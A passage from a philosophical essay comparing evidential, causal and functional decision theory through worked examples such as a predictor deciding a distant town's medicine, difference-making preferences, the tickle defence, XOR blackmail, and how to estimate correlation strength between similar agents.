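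This depends on whether good news about the town is a reason to let the patient die, and a causalist and an evidentialist can disagree about that without either misusing the word "pursue". The deterministic copies and Ahmed's bet make it hard to maintain that an agent should *never* give weight to what its choice indicates about things it can't affect, but they don't show that it should always do so. When the predictor is fallible, the agent could take the dose and find that the town has its ten as well, and a causalist can reasonably say that this possibility is why the case should be treated differently. An evidentialist will reply that this outcome has a probability of only 1% if the agent takes the dose, and that one shouldn't let ten people's survival become so unlikely for the sake of one.

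## Whether the agent wants a better world or wants to make the difference

The case for declining the dose assumes that the agent wants as many people as possible to live, wherever they are and whoever saves them. EDT doesn't supply that aim. MacAskill and colleagues point out that a decision theory specifies how an agent should act on the values and beliefs it already has, not how it should value outcomes. Two followers of EDT can therefore agree about everything the predictor has done and still choose differently because they want different things.

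### Three ends

An agent may want the world to be better. It may instead want to make the world better itself, so that good it didn't help cause doesn't count. Or it may care only that things go well within the region it can affect, whoever brings that about. These ends are easy to confuse, since any of them would lead someone to help a patient in front of her.

To keep them apart, suppose the distant town is on a planet so far away that no signal from the agent could reach the patients there in their lifetimes. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, made her prediction long ago, so the doses have had time to arrive. An agent that follows EDT then expects these amounts of what it values.

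| What the agent values | Decline | Take |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved anywhere | 9.9 | 1.1 |
| Lives it causes to be saved | 0 | 1 |
| Lives saved in the region it can affect | 0 | 1 |

Only an agent that values lives saved anywhere has a reason to decline. The other two take the dose at any level of reliability, even if EDT is the correct theory. News about the town gives them no reason to decline, because it is about something they don't care about.

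Now suppose the town is next door, and the agent could visit it and help there in other ways, but still can't affect whether the doses have come. An agent that cares only about the region it can affect now counts the ten people, so it declines the dose if it follows EDT. An agent that cares only about the lives it causes to be saved still takes the dose. Caring only about the region one can affect therefore differs from caring only about one's effects.

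Under CDT, the agent takes the dose in all of these cases, whether it wants a better world or wants to make the difference. That may be why causalists rarely find the distinction urgent.

Some agents care only a little about distant people. MacAskill and colleagues mention views that discount value by distance, though they don't regard them as leading contenders. Suppose the agent values a life in the town at a fraction *d* of a life nearby. Declining is worth 9.9*d* and taking is worth 1 + 0.1*d*, so the agent should decline if *d* is above about 0.102. Even an agent that cares about the town one-eighth as much as about its neighbours will therefore let the patient die.

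An agent that isn't sure which goal it has can ask itself what it hopes for. Suppose it has taken the dose and is about to learn what happened in the town. If it hopes that the predictor made a mistake and the ten people are alive, then it cares about them. It can still defend taking the dose on causalist grounds, but it can't say that it had no concern for the town.

### Why a selfish agent gains nothing from its copies' luck

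MacAskill and colleagues argue that correlated agents raise the stakes for EDT, but only "given the assumption of altruism". The original Newcomb problem, with money in the boxes, shows why they need the assumption. With a 99% predictor, EDT values one-boxing $979,000 above two-boxing. Suppose the agent has a thousand exact copies in distant places, each with its own boxes and its own predictor. If the agent takes one box, it can be confident that all the copies do too, and that nearly all of them are now rich. But although a copy has the same character and may have the same memories, the agent can't spend the copy's winnings or feel its pleasure in winning them. The difference therefore stays at $979,000 for a selfish agent, while each copy adds another $979,000 for an agent that cares equally about everybody's winnings.

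A selfish agent that follows EDT still cooperates with its twin in the prisoner's dilemma, because the twin's choice affects what the agent receives. But the agent has no reason to choose for the sake of copies whose choices affect only themselves and their neighbours.

Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, makes the same distinction between prudential and moral choices. A person pursuing her own interests can ignore what correlated agents do far away, but he thinks that on any plausible moral theory, good and bad effects matter as much far away as nearby. Someone who thinks we owe more to our families than to strangers might deny that this holds on every plausible theory, but she could still accept that distance alone doesn't make one stranger matter less than another.

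Correlated agents can change the answer for people who are neither wholly selfish nor impartial, as most people are. Suppose an agent values its own life as much as five strangers' lives, and could save two strangers by giving up its own. Alone, it refuses. Now add *n* perfectly correlated copies facing the same choice, and suppose the agent values each copy's life as much as a stranger's. Under EDT, it weighs saving 2(*n* + 1) strangers against losing its own life and its copies' lives, which it values at 5 + *n*. With four copies the gain is 10 and the loss is 9, so it should accept. If each sacrifice saved only one stranger, the gain would be *n* + 1, which is less than 5 + *n* however many copies there are. Each copy adds to both the gain and the loss, but the agent's extra concern for its own life counts only once.

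### Benevolence and making a difference

People who want to do good often say they want to make a difference. Peter Singer and William MacAskill used that language in books for general readers in 2015. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, ask whether wanting to make a difference is the same as being benevolent. They define a purely benevolent agent as one that prefers *A* to *B* exactly when *A* is better than *B*. An agent with *difference-making preferences* prefers *A* to *B* just if, and because, the agent makes a bigger or better difference to how good things are if *A* than if *B*.

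Benevolence gives everyone the same aim, at least where they have the same relationship to the people who need help. Difference-making preferences give people different aims, because each person wants their own difference to be large. Greaves and colleagues think such preferences can therefore conflict with benevolence. In their first example, Abdullah and Jacinta are passing a pond where a child is in danger of drowning. There is room for only one rescuer, and Abdullah would do it better. Jacinta cares about her direct causal impact, so she jumps in quickly to be the one who saves the child, and the child is worse off as a result.

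A more sensible difference-maker would compare outcomes. The difference an act makes, in this *outcome-comparison* sense, is how much better things are if the agent does it than if the agent does nothing. Jacinta should then leave the rescue to Abdullah, as a benevolent person would.

But outcome comparison can still produce strange preferences. Jon hears of a landslide in a neighbouring town. If it is severe, his help will save six more people and 14 will still die. If it is mild, his help will save two more and one will still die. Jon hopes it is severe because he will save more lives. Greaves and colleagues compare him to a patient who hopes for a worse disease so that treatment can save more years of his life. They allow that Jon's preference may be harmless in practice, since he can't control how severe the landslide is and will help either way.

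That comfort depends on CDT, because for an evidentialist, hoping for a worse disaster can become a reason to act. In a variation that Greaves and colleagues don't discuss, two equally good roads lead to the town, and a 99% reliable predictor reinforced the hillside some years ago if and only if she foresaw that Jon would take the north road. Without the reinforcement, the landslide is severe. If Jon follows EDT and wants to save as many people as possible himself, he takes the south road. He can then expect to save 5.96 people instead of 2.04, but the expected number who die anyway rises from 1.13 to 13.87. A benevolent follower of EDT takes the north road, and a follower of CDT has no reason to prefer either.

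Greaves and colleagues do not discuss EDT, or differences that an agent makes without causing them, but their definition allows both a causal and an evidential reading. They compare outcomes within each possible state of the world, so the result depends on how one describes the states. If the states are "the town has its doses" and "the town has none", taking the dose makes things better by one life in each. If they are "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong", taking the dose makes things nine lives worse in the first and eleven lives better in the second, an average of 8.8 lives worse. A difference-maker who used the second description would decline the dose. The causal reading, used in the table of three ends, seems closer to what people mean when they say they want to make a difference.

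### Difference-making and risk

Greaves and colleagues argue mainly against combining difference-making with risk aversion. Someone is risk-averse about a quantity if she would accept less of it on average in return for more certainty. In their example, Mustafa has $1,000 to give and is choosing between a charity that distributes bednets against malaria and one that treats parasitic worms. He thinks the bednets do slightly more good on average, but each charity has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. If he splits the money, the chance that his gift achieves nothing may fall to 25%.

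Splitting makes sense if Mustafa is averse to risk in the difference *he* makes, but aversion to risk in how good the *world* is doesn't give him the same reason to split. A simpler case shows why the two kinds of risk aversion differ. A fair coin determines how good the outcome is, and *x* is a small positive number.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
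| Option B | 10 | 20 + *x* |

Option A gives an even chance of 10 or 20 units of good, and option B gives an even chance of 10 or 20 + *x*, where *x* is positive. Anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose B. But the difference the agent makes is 10 for certain under A, and either 0 or 20 + *x* under B. If the agent measures the worth of a difference by its square root, which is one way of being risk-averse, then with *x* = 1, A has an expected worth of 3.16 and B only 2.29, so the agent chooses A. Greaves and colleagues say that such an agent violates *stochastic dominance*, because it prefers A even though B is at least as likely to reach any given level of goodness and more likely to reach some.

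Agents who are averse to risk in the difference they each make can also bring about a worse outcome as a group. Suppose Rio and Renzo each choose between Safe and Risky. Safe saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing *x* lives. Risky saves either four lives or none, and if both choose it, exactly one of them will save four. When *x* is small enough, such agents both choose Safe, and the result is worth 4 − 2*x* lives. If both had chosen Risky, they would certainly have saved four lives without doing the harm.

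Greaves and colleagues blame Rio and Renzo's preferences, since the two agree about the facts and about what is good. They prove that agents who share their probabilities and their utility function, and who maximise expected utility, always have a stable combination of choices that no alternative is certain to beat. They admit that the argument isn't conclusive, because someone could deny that benevolence has to work well for groups. A similar problem arises if Rio and Renzo dislike *ambiguity* (unknown probabilities) in the difference they individually make.

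It wouldn't help Rio and Renzo to learn that they reason alike and will choose the same option. Each would still be certain to save 2 − *x* lives under Safe and uncertain how many they would save under Risky. If they followed EDT and cared about the total number of lives saved, the same knowledge would solve their problem, because they would compare 4 − 2*x* lives under Safe with 4 under Risky.

Wilkinson argues that something like this happens to every evidentialist with impartial, additive values. Suppose an agent can either save one person for certain or spin a roulette wheel with a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. The wheel saves slightly more people on average, but by the square-root measure the certain rescue is worth 1 and the wheel about 0.17. If the agent's choice is evidence that 999 others, each with a separate wheel, choose the same way, the ranking reverses. A thousand certain rescues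 are worth √1000, or 31.6, while a thousand spins are worth about 31.9, because good and bad luck nearly cancel out. The risk-averse agent should then choose the wheel.

With finitely many correlated agents, this argument doesn't rule out every kind of risk aversion. Wilkinson thinks it does if there are infinitely many and they outnumber those who tend to choose the opposite way. But the argument applies only to an agent that cares about the total. If the agent cares only about the difference it makes, the other 999 wheels are irrelevant and it still prefers the certain rescue.

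### Caring only about the region one can affect

Some philosophers have a theoretical motive for limiting concern to what an agent can affect. An *axiology* is a theory of which worlds are better than others. An additive axiology, such as total utilitarianism, sums each individual's separate contribution to the value of a world. Average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by their average welfare, isn't additive. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that many non-additive views come to agree with additive ones when an act leaves a large enough background population unaffected. Average utilitarians may not welcome this, since they hold their view partly because it gives different answers from additive views.

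They could avoid this by ignoring most of the background. Under a *causal domain restriction*, a proposal that Tarsney and Thomas take from Nick Bostrom, an agent applies its axiology only to the populations that might exist in its causal future.

Tarsney and Thomas object that this abandons one of the most attractive features of consequentialism, the idea that we have reason to make the world better from an impartial point of view. If an act makes the world better, that is an obvious reason to do it. It's harder to see why improving the agent's own future light cone (the part of space and time that a signal from the agent could reach) should count in an act's favour when the act makes the world as a whole worse.

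Their second objection is that agents with the same theory and the same information can work against each other. Suppose *A* and *B* are both average utilitarians who consider only their own causal futures. *A* chooses first and can create either one person with welfare 0 who will be dead by the time *B* chooses, or one person with welfare −1 who will live later. *B* can then create either three people with welfare 5 or one person with welfare 6.

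If *A* creates the earlier person, *B* ignores that person and creates the one with welfare 6, which gives an average of 3 by *A*'s standard. If *A* creates the later person, whose welfare is −1, *B* has to count that person and creates the three people, because that gives an average of 3.5 instead of 2.5. *A* prefers 3.5 to 3, so *A* creates the later person. But both would have done better by their own standards if *A* had created the earlier person and *B* the three people, with an average of 3.75 for *A* and 5 for *B*.

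This objection applies only to non-separable values. An axiology is *separable* if, for any populations *X*, *Y* and *Z*, *X* together with *Z* is better than *Y* together with *Z* exactly when *X* is better than *Y*. If *A* and *B* were total utilitarians, *B* would create the three people whatever *A* did, since 15 is more than 6, and *A* would have no reason to create somebody with a bad life. Tarsney and Thomas also argue that the restriction may not achieve its purpose, because our light cones contain huge populations, including perhaps 10¹³ wild mammals over the next century, whose numbers and welfare our acts barely change. This argument, too, matters only to someone with non-separable values who wants to avoid agreeing with an additive view.

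The loss of an impartial standpoint is also a problem for separable values, but under CDT only in principle. A total utilitarian who ignores everything she can't affect will choose the same acts as one who counts it, because what she ignores is the same whichever act she chooses. Tarsney and Thomas assume CDT for this reason and leave other theories to future research.

Under EDT, the town is no longer background, so leaving it out changes which act is best even if the agent simply adds up lives. Taking the dose improves the agent's region but is strong evidence that the world as a whole is worse. Tarsney and Thomas found something close to this hard to justify.

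Separable values don't prevent every conflict here either. Suppose two distant agents each have one dose, and a different predictor for each region sent it ten doses if and only if she foresaw that the other region's agent would decline. If both agents care only about their own regions, both take the dose, and each region can expect 1.1 survivors, compared with 9.9 if both had declined. Causalists with impartial values would do no better, but impartial evidentialists would both decline.

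### Integrity and responsibility

Greaves and colleagues suspect that people who want to make a difference really want a more meaningful life. They find this incoherent in someone who hopes to find meaning through benevolence, since she would be giving up real benevolence for what they call a "semi-egoistic halfway house". That seems a fair criticism of Jacinta and Jon, but there is a better case for caring about one's own part in things.

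A better defence appeals to responsibility and needn't involve any wish for glory. If the agent declines and the patient dies, he can complain that the agent had the cure and let him die. If the agent takes the dose and the town has none, the ten people there can complain about the predictor, who had doses and didn't send them. It's hard to see what complaint they would have against the agent, which had no way of helping them.

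Bernard Williams made a related point about *integrity*. He thought utilitarianism treats people as channels for producing good results and leaves too little room for the commitments that make their actions their own. In his best-known example, Jim can shoot one captive to save the rest, and if he refuses, they will all be shot. Most philosophers think he should shoot, but many of them also think he has strong reasons not to. Greaves and colleagues accept that direct causal impact might matter morally in a similar way. They are more doubtful that this can defend difference-making, because people who want to make a difference usually mean to be benevolent. That criticism doesn't apply to an agent that openly puts its responsibilities ahead of benevolence.

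Responsibility supports giving special weight to the claims of people one could help, but not a difference-maker's wish to have as large an impact as possible. Jacinta has nothing to answer for if Abdullah saves the child, so responsibility gives her no reason to jump in first. Nor does it give Jon a reason to hope for a worse landslide.

It also isn't plausible that these claims always come first. Suppose the dose in front of the agent would only cure a headache, and the predictor had a million doses to send. An agent that cares only about the difference it makes would treat the headache without feeling torn. Someone who feels torn either has doubts about CDT or cares about the distant patients, and if she cares about them, she has to decide how much more her own patient matters. In the original case, a follower of EDT who values every life equally but places extra value on saving one herself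 should take the dose only if that extra value is greater than 8.8 lives.

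## How to tell whether a choice is real evidence about other agents' choices

In the distant-town case, the agent knows by stipulation that the predictor is right 99 times in a hundred. Real agents have much less information. An agent may notice that people who act in a certain way tend to have some disease, or that another agent seems to think as it does, and it has to decide whether its own choice is evidence about the disease or the other agent's choice. Many correlations that look relevant disappear on inspection, and even a committed evidentialist should ignore those.

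It helps to ask first where the correlation between the agent's choice and other agents' choices comes from, then whether it runs through the agent's current deliberation, and finally how much of it remains once the agent knows its own motives.

### Chocolate and migraine

Suppose a certain bodily state makes people want chocolate and later gives them a migraine, and doctors have mistakenly concluded that chocolate causes the migraine. The case comes from Price's *Agency and probabilistic causality* (1991). *Egan and Agents*, a paper on where EDT goes wrong, quotes his conclusion that this is good news for chocolate lovers with migraines, since there is no point in giving up chocolate.

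Some constructed numbers show why EDT seems to disagree. Migraine has a probability of 0.9 with the state and 0.1 without it. The state is present in 87.5% of people who eat chocolate and 12.5% of people who abstain. The probability of a migraine is then

0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8 for eaters, and

0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.1 = 0.2 for abstainers.

If eating chocolate is worth 1 and a migraine is worth −10, the values that *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses for smoking and a cancer gene, then eating has an expected value of 1 − 8 = −7 and abstaining has an expected value of −2. A follower of EDT who goes by these figures therefore gives up chocolate.

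The correlation comes from the bodily state. That state affects the agent's deliberation only by producing a desire, and it doesn't depend on how the agent weighs that desire against its fear of a migraine. If the agent already knows whether it is in the state, eating gives it no further evidence.

Most people can't observe the state, but they can notice a craving. Suppose 87.5% of people with the craving are in the state, whether or not they give in. An agent that feels the craving already has an 80% chance of a migraine, and abstaining won't lower that chance.

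| What the agent knows | Eat | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| It is in the state | −8 | −9 |
| It is not in the state | 0 | −1 |
| It has the craving | −7 | −8 |

Eating is better by one point in every row. This is the *tickle defence* of EDT, developed by the philosopher Ellery Eells. The "tickle" is the craving, or anything else the agent can notice in itself before acting that is evidence of the bad outcome. An agent following EDT should use all its evidence, including evidence about itself, and if it does, it will eat the chocolate.

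### The limits of the tickle defence

The defence works only if the agent can tell what is motivating its choice. In the best-known medical case, the *smoking lesion*, an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. If smoking is a perfect sign of the lesion, EDT values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, the same values as in Newcomb's problem.

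But an agent that notices how much it loves smoking already has the evidence about the lesion that choosing to smoke would give it. The problem remains only if the agent chooses based on desires it doesn't know it has. Eells complained that this was contrived, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree. To analyze the case using FDT, they have to give the agent one of two sets of preferences without telling it which. Smoking is then better by $1,000 multiplied by the probability that the agent has the lesion, because only in that case does its current reasoning control what it does.

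A more serious worry is that the defence may apply too widely. Yudkowsky and Soares note that it can also lead a follower of EDT to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If knowing one's motives removes the evidence there, it should also remove the evidence in the distant-town case.

Whether the agent's choice is evidence about the prediction depends on what the predictor looked at. Suppose she gave the agent a questionnaire about its values and predicted its choice from the answers. The agent can review the same answers and estimate what she predicted. If it concludes that there is a 70% chance that she sent the doses, it should use that figure for both options, so taking the dose is worth 8 lives and declining is worth 7. But suppose she followed the agent's whole line of reasoning to the last step. The agent can't know what she predicted until it reaches that step itself, so its choice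 still gives it new evidence about her prediction.

In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger studies this question with models in which an agent revises its beliefs as it deliberates. Critics had used such models to argue that introspection doesn't break the link between act and prediction. Huttegger argues that introspection sometimes does break it when deliberation is adequately understood, though he calls his proposal modest.

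*Egan and Agents* raises a different problem, that an agent that treats its own tendencies as evidence may never settle on a choice. If it tends to abstain, it concludes that it probably isn't in the bad state, so it decides to eat. But a tendency to eat suggests that it is in the bad state, so it then decides to abstain. The chocolate case doesn't seem to work this way. Once the agent has taken its tendency into account, it should use the same probability of migraine for both acts, and eating is then better whatever that probability is. The agent keeps switching only if it keeps going back to the probabilities it started with.

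The worry is justified for another case in the same paper, which Andy Egan devised. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and he thinks only a psychopath would press it. Leaning towards pressing is therefore evidence that it would kill him, while leaning away makes it look safer. Because what he learns about himself changes what he expects pressing to cause, self-knowledge can leave him undecided.

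### What survives between exact twins

If two agents are copies of the same program, one's choice is evidence about the other's, however much it introspects. A copy that knows all its own beliefs and goals also knows the other's, but not what either will do, because neither has finished working it out. In the version that MacDermott and colleagues use, the agent can see that its opponent has the same source code, but it can find out what the code does only by deciding. When it decides to cooperate, it learns something about its twin that it couldn't have learned from its motives alone.

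The twins can have a common source without a shared history. Yudkowsky and Soares's two calculators would still give the same answer if humans had built one and aliens the other. But if a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

*Egan and Agents* proposes a stricter test, which would reject the evidence in the twins case as well as the migraine case. If an act doesn't affect some feature of the world, that feature is the same whichever option the agent chooses. The agent knows this, but EDT still compares the options as if they differed in that feature. The paper recommends giving the feature the same "fictive" probability under both options for that one decision, by default the average of its two conditional probabilities. In the chocolate case, the average probability of migraine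 is 0.5, so eating is worth −4 and abstaining −5. In the distant-town case, the average probability that the doses arrived is also 0.5, so taking the dose is worth 6 lives and declining 5.

This test gives the right answer about chocolate. But for two deterministic copies, it relies on the same impossible outcomes as the causalist's argument for defecting. The paper acknowledges that the test brings in an aspect of CDT. An evidentialist can therefore regard it as a statement of the causalist's view rather than an independent way to tell real from spurious evidence.

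### Agents that are only partly alike

Most agents that resemble each other are not copies. *Correlation strength*, or *r*, is how much an agent's choosing an act, instead of its alternative, raises the probability that another agent chooses it too. If *x* and *y* are the two options,

*r* = P(the other chooses *x* | the agent chooses *x*) − P(the other chooses *x* | the agent chooses *y*).

The two prisoners who have an 80% chance of doing the same thing therefore have an *r* of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Two agents can agree often and still have a low *r*. Suppose two strangers each cooperate 90% of the time, for unrelated reasons. They will make the same choice 82% of the time, but *r* is zero, because neither can learn anything about the other's choice from her own.

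In principle, an agent can estimate the probabilities EDT needs by observing similar agents in the same decision problem and recording what they saw, what they chose and how they fared, as MacDermott and colleagues describe. This is feasible with a predictor who has a long record, but much harder with a distant agent that nobody has observed. Even with good records, someone has to decide which agents are similar enough to include.

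Another approach is to compare the agents' reasoning directly. *Logical Correlation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says there is no established way to do this and suggests a formula for computer programs. The formula measures how far apart two programs' outputs are, then works backwards through the steps each program took and adds up the differences, with a discount factor. The smaller the total, the stronger the correlation.

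The formula doesn't specify how to weigh matching outputs against similar reasoning when the two conflict. One agent may decline a dose because of an evidential calculation, and another because of a religious vow. A third may do the same calculation as the first but make a mistake at the end and take the dose. The first agent's choice matches the second's but seems to depend on the same reasoning as the third's. Similar code is also an unreliable guide, because two programs could be identical except that the second reverses its answer just before acting, which would make *r* −1.

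An agent therefore often has to work with a rough range for *r*. That may be enough if every value in the range supports the same choice. If the range isn't enough, a precise-looking figure won't help unless the agent can say where it came from.

### XOR blackmail

In some cases, a choice is still evidence about an outcome even when the agent has complete self-knowledge and the outcome doesn't depend on its reasoning. An agent following EDT would then choose differently from one following FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of *XOR blackmail*, named after the logical term for "exactly one of two".

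A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house has no termites and she would pay, or it has termites and she wouldn't. The letter explains all this.

| | She would pay | She would refuse |
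|---|---|---|
| No termites | Letter | No letter |
| Termites | No letter | Letter |

Suppose the letter arrives. A follower of EDT pays, because she reasons that if she pays, she has no termites and loses only $1,000, but if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. A follower of CDT refuses, because she gives termites the same probability whether or not she pays, and refusing saves $1,000. A follower of FDT also refuses, because she reasons that if her decision procedure gave a different answer, the prediction and whether she gets a letter would change, but her chance of having termites would not.

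Suppose 1% of houses have termites. Of a thousand homeowners who would pay, the 990 without termites get the letter and pay a total of $990,000. Of a thousand who would refuse, the ten with termites get the letter and pay nothing. Each group has ten houses with termites, so the average loss is $10,990 for the payers and $10,000 for the refusers. The track record therefore counts against EDT here, although it supports EDT in Newcomb's problem.

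The tickle defence doesn't help. The homeowner may understand her motives perfectly and be almost certain that she will pay. But as long as she thinks she might refuse, the letter still implies that if she refuses, the house has termites.

Asking where the correlation comes from is more useful. Before the letter arrives, her readiness to pay is no evidence about termites. The correlation appears only because the predictor writes to some homeowners and not others. An evidentialist who chose a policy before any letters went out would also refuse, since refusing has the lower average loss, but one who decides after getting the letter would pay.

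A version with lives shows how this differs from the distant-town case. Suppose ten doses are on their way to the town, and there is a 50% chance that a storm stops them. A perfect predictor, who can't affect the doses, writes to the agent in just two cases: the doses arrived and the agent will decline its own dose on reading the letter, or they didn't arrive and the agent will take its dose. When the letter comes, EDT values declining at ten lives and taking the dose at one. Yet agents that decline only when they get the letter average 5.5 survivors, while agents that always take their dose average 6. The prediction here determines only whether the agent gets a letter, whereas in the distant-town case it determines whether the town gets its doses.

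### Resemblance, prediction and the search for evidence

An agent might expect its cooperation to be correlated with another agent's because it thinks the two reason similarly, or because it thinks the other agent is predicting its choice and will cooperate if it foresees cooperation. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden separates these reasons and studies the first. He assumes that no agent's choice is evidence about anything another agent observes before choosing, and that their choices are correlated only because they may be following similar algorithms.

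In symmetrical cases his results match common sense. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3. Paying is worthwhile for each if 3*r* is greater than 1, so *r* has to be above one third. Now suppose each has a button that reveals whether *r* is 0.5 or 0.1, which they think equally likely. If they pay without looking, the average *r* is 0.3 and each expects to lose 10 cents. If they look and pay only when *r* is 0.5, each expects to gain 25 cents, so they should press the button if it costs less than that.

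The evidence might be a fact about Bob, such as which algorithm he uses. It might also be what Alice would conclude if she thought harder about what makes two agents correlated. Finnveden warns that standard probability theory has trouble with this second kind of evidence, because it involves uncertainty about logic and philosophy.

Correlations needn't be equally strong in both directions. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit in a circle, and before choosing, each sees what the person on one side did. Each then has little acausal influence on that person but may have a good deal on the person on the other side. Say that Alice's choice has an *r* of 0.5 with Bob's, Bob's with Carol's, and Carol's with Alice's, and that *r* is zero in the other direction. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. If Alice sends money to Bob, that is evidence that Bob sends money to Carol, which doesn't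 benefit Alice. If Alice sends money to Carol, that is evidence that Bob sends money to Alice, for an expected gain of 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. So Alice should send money to Carol, who can influence her, rather than to Bob, whom she can influence.

Suppose each person can also pay 10 cents to learn whether one of these links is total or absent, with equal odds. Alice probably gains more by checking whether Carol can influence her than by checking whether she can influence Bob, though the second check seems more natural. If she checks her link to Bob and sends Carol money only if it is real, Bob would probably do the same and send Alice money only if his link to Carol is real. Her expected gain then falls to 15 cents. If she instead checks whether Carol can influence her, Bob's matching policy is to check whether Alice can influence him. He then pays in exactly the cases where her choice affects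 his, and her expected gain rises to 90 cents. Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and says he is still puzzled by it. It also depends on his assumption about prediction. He notes that an agent facing a predictor probably wants to know how accurate the predictor is.

An agent should not count its own decision as evidence about these links. If Alice first settles what she will do and then asks how far Carol's choice could raise the probability of it, the answer is zero. Other evidence is safe under Finnveden's assumption. Let *e* be what Alice might learn, *x* and *y* Carol's options, and *x*′ Alice's counterpart of *x*. If Carol's choice is no evidence about *e*, then

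Σ P(*e*) · [P(*x*′ | *x*, *e*) − P(*x*′ | *y*, *e*)] = P(*x*′ | *x*) − P(*x*′ | *y*).

The left side is the average *r* after looking, and the right side is *r* before. Looking may show that a correlation is stronger or weaker than it seemed, but it can't be expected to show a weaker one on average.

A follower of EDT may still have reasons to avoid information. If Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of gaining power later, each may have reason now to commit to helping the other, but the winner may lose that reason after learning the outcome. New information can also make Alice's later self resemble different agents from the ones that matter to her present choice. Suppose Alice is building a machine that can pay $1 to send Bob $10. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob has built a similar machine and a 50% chance that his never pays. From her machine's position, paying is evidence that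 Bob's machine pays, for an expected gain of $4. But Alice should count only correlations with the decision she is making now, which is what machine to build. If that decision is no evidence about what Bob builds or what his machine does, she does better by building one that never pays.

Predictors can give a follower of EDT a stronger reason not to look. In an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the predictor in Newcomb's problem threatens to reveal what is in the box unless the agent pays £100,000, and a follower of EDT would pay. Similarly, suppose somebody offers the agent a free report from the distant town before it chooses. If a follower of EDT had the report, it would take the dose whatever the report contained. If the predictor is still 99% reliable, the agent can expect 1.1 survivors with the report and 9.9 without it, so it turns the report down.

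### Misleading populations and convenient reference classes

The chocolate figures came from people who ate or abstained without thinking about what their choice indicated. An agent that has read about the bodily state chooses in a different way. If the survey had equally many eaters and abstainers, half of the people in it were in the state. Suppose a random thousand people who know all this choose on the basis of an argument. Whether the argument leads them all to eat or all to abstain, half will still be in the state and half will get migraines. Abstaining gains them nothing, though the survey seemed to show that it cut the risk from 80% to 20%.

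Yudkowsky and Soares make the same complaint about the smoking lesion. If everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking couldn't be correlated with the lesion. The figures could be accurate only if the agent, without knowing it, lived among people who decide differently. They recommend that philosophers abandon the case.

*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* makes a similar distinction in a puzzle where the soda people have drunk influences which ice cream they choose. It defends choosing the ice cream associated with the lucky soda, unless the agent knows about the connection and earlier subjects didn't. So an agent should check what the people in a track record knew before relying on it.

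An agent's own past can mislead it in the same way. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, an agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would have done, and it then needs a $1,000 check-up. If an agent that follows EDT believes it takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray has struck, it will take the $1, and its behaviour will keep confirming the belief. The remedy seems to be for the agent to ask what follows from taking the $100 *after deciding to*, since its record contains no evidence about that.

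Even with the right kind of population, the agent has to decide whom to count as similar, and it can easily choose a group that gives the answer it wants. Suppose a thousand other agents face the same choice. A hundred of them reason almost exactly as the agent does, with an *r* of 0.8, and the other 900 have little in common with it, so their *r* is 0.05. Choosing an act then raises the expected number of others who choose it by 80 + 45 = 125. The agent could inflate this figure to 800 by applying 0.8 to everyone, or reduce it to zero by counting only exact copies.

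An agent is safer deciding which agents her choice is evidence about, and what counts as making the same choice, before working out what is at stake. Finnveden notes that if pressing a button is worth a certain sacrifice for Alice but not for Bob, pressing it is probably not the same choice for both. The agent must also count benefits and downsides across the same group. A voter who treats her vote as a sign that millions of fellow supporters will turn out should also count the hours they will spend in line, if she cares about their time. She also can't leave out agents who reason like her but would use that reasoning for ends she opposes.

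## How to work out how much causal benefit to give up

Suppose an agent follows EDT, cares equally about everyone's good, and has good evidence that its choice correlates with the choices of other agents who share its values. It still has to work out which act this evidence favors. Counting the other agents often makes a choice more important without changing which option is best, and an agent that misses this can give up causal benefits for nothing.

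### Separate projects

An agent can save ten people by one method or eight by another. *N* other agents in other places have the same two options, and no project affects any other. The agent's choice correlates with each of theirs with strength *r*.

Using the better method causes two more people to live. It also raises the expected number of other agents who use that method by *rN*, and each of them saves two more people. The gap between the two methods under EDT is therefore

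2 + 2 × *rN* = 2(1 + *rN*).

With 1,000 other agents and an *r* of 0.5, the gap is 1,002 lives instead of two. A follower of CDT, who counts only the two, still chooses the same method. The ranking changes only if the agents tend to do the opposite of each other. If *r* were −0.01, the gap would be 2(1 − 10) = −18, and the agent should use the causally worse method.

The most the agent should give up doesn't grow with the number of agents either. In the version of the distant-town case with *k* doses, declining is better by 9.8 − *k* lives. If *N* other agents each have their own town and predictor, declining is better by (9.8 − *k*)(1 + *rN*) lives. For any positive *r*, the limit is still just under 9.8 lives.

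An agent who multiplies an act's benefits to account for similar agents should also multiply its drawbacks, which are easy to forget. Suppose that wearing a bicycle helmet gives a cyclist $3 worth of safety and $5 worth of annoyance on each ride, and that her choice has an *r* of 0.5 with those of 10,000 similar cyclists. If she multiplies only the safety by 5,001 (one for herself plus half of 10,000), she compares $15,003 with $5 and wears the helmet. But the other cyclists find helmets annoying too, so she should compare $15,003 with $25,005 and ride without one, as she would have if she had considered only herself.

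The answer could change if she cared about strangers' safety and not their comfort, but her values would then explain the difference. The multiplication is also valid only if the other cyclists decide as she does, and very few people consider acausal influence when they buy a helmet.

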